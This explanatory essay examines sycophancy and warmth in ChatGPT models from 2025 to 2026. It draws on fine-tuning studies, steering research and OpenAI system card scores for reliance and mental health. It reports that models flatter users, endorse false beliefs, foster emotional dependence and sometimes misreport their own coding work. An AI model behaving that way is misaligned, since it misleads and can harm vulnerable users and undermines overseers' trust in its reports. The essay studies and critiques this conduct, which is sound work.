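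A system prompt asking for warmth also caused errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training. When users stated false beliefs, however, it reached 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. Both results are relevant because OpenAI may have used either method in August.

The published study makes slightly more cautious claims than the preprint. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included only two models in the cold control and reported a statistically significant gap between cold and warm in around 90% of conditions. The Nature version adds GPT-4o to the control and reports a significant gap in 79%. The title also changed from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

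None of these results come from GPT-5. Nature received the paper on 11 August 2025, four days before the update. The rewriting instructions, reproduced in the preprint, asked for messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with validation and reassurance, which is much warmer than OpenAI's "Good question". The Oxford models also learned only to imitate warm answers, with no reward for accuracy and no penalty for sycophancy, whereas OpenAI had used such a penalty on GPT-5. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may have better methods, and that they may have overestimated the risk if few real users combine an emotion, a disclosure and a factual question in one message. They also say they may have underestimated it, partly because they trained the models on everyday conversations rather than intimate ones.

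The study does give a good idea of where OpenAI needed to look. The damage barely showed up in standard tests and was worst when users were sad or mistaken. Rates of sycophancy also vary a lot by subject. Willison quotes Anthropic's analysis of its own chatbot, Claude, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and treated the two subjects as exceptions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which compares recent chatbots and places OpenAI's much later GPT-5.4 in the middle, found more sycophancy in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model. An average over short,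 varied conversations could miss all these patterns.

### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the Oxford explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that fine-tuning on old ChatGPT conversations can damage a model whatever the tone, because those conversations look so little like the tests. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm ones. The original answers did at least as much harm as the warm ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set of answers. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 49% to 35% with the original answers and to 44% with the warm ones.

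This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the Oxford result, because the Oxford cold control used the same conversations as the warm training and did little harm. One likely reason for the difference is model size. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the cold control had 32 billion, and the Oxford team had found Llama-8b unusually fragile. Cold rewriting may also make answers more accurate and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. To settle the matter, someone would have to train large models on the original answers.

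Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, with every answer written warmly. Llama's empathy score rose, its general knowledge and resistance to misconceptions did not change, and its mathematics score fell by one point. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. Such contradictions are closer to sycophancy than factual errors are. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with warmth for emotional support and firmness where users invited agreement, all three models were more honest than their uniformly warm versions.

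Their direct test of sycophancy is less informative, because the models had almost no room to get worse. Llama gave non-sycophantic answers only 3.7% of the time before any training and 9.6% after the most effective training.

The emotional results don't fully match Oxford's either. When Shi and colleagues added sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to questions, the models became more honest and slightly less sycophantic, although medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. Prompting gave a result closer to Oxford's. A uniformly warm system prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content and directness for facts scored highest of all the prompts. If OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer with a system prompt, the wording probably mattered a lot.

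How much agreeableness raises sycophancy seems to depend on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models. Agreeableness raised sycophancy markedly in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and much less in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. For some models, having an explicit persona reduced sycophancy.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., October 2026) is the paper that comes closest to what Mowshowitz asked for. The researchers looked for warmth and sycophancy inside language models, mostly Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. For each trait, they averaged the model's internal activity over examples that show the trait and over examples that don't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Steering means pushing the activity along that direction while the model answers.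 The directions for warmth and sycophancy were similar, so steering one trait also changes the other. The researchers therefore changed the coordinates so that they could adjust each trait separately.

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, usual method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

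Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, much as users said had happened between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Separating the warmth and sycophancy directions recovered only some of it. Adding warmth to the unsteered model did not make it more sycophantic, but its sycophancy score was already close to the ceiling at 85. The model whose sycophancy the researchers had already reduced is a fairer comparison with the August update, and adding warmth to it raised the score from 46.0 to 51.5. Ogasawara and colleagues consider that a small difference, but OpenAI would have to call it an increase in a ChatGPT release note.

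## What later tests and releases showed, October 2025 to December 2026

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the warmer GPT-5 Instant of 15 August with a version it had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the two versions on new tests of emotional reliance and mental health. The August version's scores are the most direct public evidence of how the warmer model behaved.

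### The August model on the October tests

In these tests, a language model grades each answer against the relevant OpenAI policy, and the score, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break it. The reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and the mental health test covers users who may be having isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The August model scored 0.507 on reliance and 0.273 on mental health, so about half of its answers in the reliance test and nearly three quarters in the mental health test broke the policy.

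OpenAI published a second set of scores for the same model on 12 November 2025, in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

| Model (higher is better) | Reliance, October | Reliance, November | Mental health, October | Mental health, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
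| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | – | 0.883 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 | – | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 | – | 0.684 |

OpenAI did not explain why the August model's reliance score rose by 18 points. It had warned in October that the new tests might change, but the August model's scores also changed on older subjects, such as personal data (from 0.876 to 0.966), so OpenAI had probably changed the conversations or the grader for the whole set. Such a large rise for a model that hadn't changed is a good reason to treat both figures with caution, though the October version did far better in both.

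The conversations were also unusually hard. In a companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it chose the more than 1,000 conversations in each test because they were likely to draw out bad answers. Most are very long, and a past model has already behaved badly in the earlier turns, so the model under test has to change course. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

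Choosing conversations this way also tends to exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model fails in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and its developer builds a test from those 50. The old model will score close to zero, while a new model that fails just as often, but in a different 50 conversations, could score close to 100%. OpenAI built its tests around the failures of its "existing models", which probably included the August model.

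Some of the improvement was real, though. OpenAI estimates that the October version gave about 80% fewer undesired answers on reliance in live traffic than the August version, and 65% fewer on mental health. According to the October figures, failure rates on the hard tests fell by 95% for reliance and 90% for mental health.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, although they compared the October version with GPT-4o. They found 42% fewer undesired answers on reliance and 39% fewer on mental health, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had already written in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If both mental health figures measured the same thing, for every 100 bad answers from GPT-4o the launch model gave at most 75 and the October version 61. The October update would then have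 removed less than a fifth of the launch model's bad answers, far less than 65%. The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, but the result clearly depends a lot on who grades the answers and which conversations they see.

Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the October figures a week after they appeared. It cited OpenAI's warning that future measurements might not be comparable, and asked how independent the clinicians were and whether they had helped to train the model or only judged it afterwards. OpenAI had partly answered the last question by saying that some of the clinicians had written ideal responses.

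### What the scores say about warmth

OpenAI has never published a score on these tests for GPT-5 with its original personality of 7 August. That colder version might have scored just as badly, so the figures cannot show that the added warmth did any harm.

Like the fast default model, the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, did poorly on mental health, scoring only 0.466. This hints that warmth was not the main problem there. OpenAI had been sending conversations that showed acute distress to this model, according to its release note of 3 October. On reliance, the reasoning model scored 0.812, better than the August default's 0.688. But the two models differ in much more than tone, and the August announcement didn't make clear whether the reasoning model had become warmer too.

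The scores are much more informative about OpenAI's testing. On 15 August the company cited only its sycophancy evaluations, and those scores could stay unchanged even if the model broke OpenAI's reliance policy in three to five of every ten hard conversations.

In an example from the companion post, a user tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. In the answer OpenAI wants, ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes talking to people harder. If ChatGPT instead said that it loved their talks too and would always be there, the reply could easily pass a sycophancy test, because it doesn't flatter the user or endorse a false belief. But it would encourage the attachment that the reliance policy is about.

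Outside tests support the view that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o but had this weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's advice as specific to the user's condition, but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at MIT also found large improvements in how the model handled simulated mental health crises, except that it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

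### "Code Orange" and a warmer GPT-5.1

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions.

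OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That can be true, and a company can gain daily users without making anyone more dependent. But OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in its earlier research with MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear from the reporters' account whether heavy use caused those outcomes or unhappy people used ChatGPT more.

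On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, whose Instant version it described as "warmer by default". The announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), compares old and new answers to several prompts, including one from a user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people probably didn't, because we overestimate how much others notice our mishaps, and suggests keeping a stain-removing pen. GPT-5.1 Thinking gives the same reassurance, then adds that such moments make the user more likable and that colleagues "probably respected that you powered through". The model had no information about what the colleagues thought. OpenAI chose this answer to advertise the new tone, and it is at least a borderline case of sycophancy by the company's wider description.

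GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both new tests. OpenAI called each result a "slight regression", which is a fair description of the scores, but the failure rate more than doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled on reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI reported that early measurements on live users also pointed to worse performance on reliance but a slight improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. The new model still beat the August one on every test of disallowed content.

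Warmth is an obvious possible cause, but GPT-5.1 Instant also followed instructions more closely and could decide to reason before answering. The results for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which also had a warmer default tone, are mixed. Its mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684 and its reliance score fell from 0.812 to 0.785, but its reliance results on live users improved with high confidence. If making a model warmer does harm, it seems more likely to affect reliance than how the model handles delusions, and good training can apparently outweigh the harm.

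OpenAI was more open about this release than about the August update. It published scores, identified where the model had got worse and explained how uncertain its live measurements were. But it also released the model knowing that it had declined on both tests, and promised to investigate after launch. Outsiders still couldn't see much of the evidence behind the scores. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison called the document "somewhat frustrating" because it contained "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories. He referred to the two new benchmarks as "the ChatGPT Psychosis benchmarks".

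### Giving users the dial

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI delivered much of the customisation that Altman had said in August was the real solution. Users could choose from eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Friendly was a new name for Listener, one of the four personalities from the GPT-5 launch. OpenAI also began a trial of separate settings for warmth, conciseness and emoji use. By January 2026 the warmth and emoji settings were in the ordinary personalisation menu.

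This lets users who dislike phrases like "Great question" turn the warmth down, but it also lets the people most at risk of becoming attached to ChatGPT turn it up. ChatGPT can also offer to change the settings when a user keeps asking for a certain tone. In November, OpenAI published one set of safety scores per model, without a breakdown by style. With eight styles and an assumed three levels of warmth, there would already be 24 combinations to test.

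OpenAI did set a limit that applies whatever style a user picks. On 27 October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec, "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even with users who see ChatGPT as a companion. According to OpenAI's release notes, it has "root" authority, which users and developers cannot override. A user can ask for more warmth, but not for a companion that helps them withdraw from other people. However, the Model Spec describes only intended behaviour, and GPT-5.1's lower reliance score came just two weeks later.

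OpenAI kept adjusting the default tone through the first half of 2026. On 22 January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded". On 3 March it said GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats. On 16 March it cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to keep chatting, much as the April update had. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant sound more natural in everyday conversation. OpenAI did not mention a sycophancy test in its notes on any of these updates.

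OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave 15 days. It later gave 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Since at least November, users campaigning under the hashtag #Keep4o had complained that style settings could not reproduce a model that had adapted to them personally. Attached users had said something similar about the warmer GPT-5 in August.

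### Sycophancy in 2026

The system card for GPT-5's launch included sycophancy scores, but the cards for three later ChatGPT default models have no section on the subject. These are the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026). OpenAI may still run the test internally. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian magazine report on the end of ChatGPT's yes-man era, still relied on figures from the GPT-5 launch 14 months earlier.

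Reliance now gets more attention than sycophancy. In the newer tests, a simulated user talks with the model and adapts to its answers, and the score is the share of the model's messages that follow the policy. These scores can't be compared with the 2025 score of 0.507, which was based only on final answers.

Reliance has gone up and down on this measure. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 in May, against 0.995 for its predecessor, a drop OpenAI considered statistically insignificant. The June update scored 0.989. The August models that replaced it, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.961 and 0.965. OpenAI judged Sol largely comparable with the June model, apart from a significant decline in its self-harm score, and saw no increase in bad answers in online tests.

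Still, about 4% of Sol's messages broke the reliance policy, compared with 1% before. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of containing at least one, compared with 18% at the lower rate. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures, and the simulated users are deliberately difficult. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on Sol in reliance, mental health and self-harm.

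OpenAI also tests its models for deception. The Astra card's section on deceiving users contains two tests, one of whether the model misreports its own coding work and one of whether it admits that its search tool is unavailable. Neither measures whether the model is honest about a user's ideas, such as whether it would call a bad business plan sound.

OpenAI has a method that could show how often a new model is sycophantic in real conversations, a question it left open in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company estimated rates of disallowed content and deception before releasing that model. It took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates can be biased, but the same method would presumably work for sycophancy.

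Anthropic has reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, according to an excerpt in Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged and give praise in proportion to merit, a much wider definition than OpenAI's "excessive flattery". OpenAI's 2026 cards give no equivalent figure for its default models, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT does better or worse than Claude.

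There is little independent evidence on recent ChatGPT models. The comparison that put GPT-5.4 in the middle of the field is one of the few independent tests. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports users' complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever. The results of a reporter's five tests didn't match those complaints, but five tests are too few to settle much.

In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues at Stanford published a larger study in Science, covering 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The Korean writer Lee (2026) summarises the results in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. The researchers gave the models real requests for advice and compared their answers with those of people. People endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used about 2,000 Reddit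 stories in which most commenters had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

The team then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again, as A/B testers had been with the April update.
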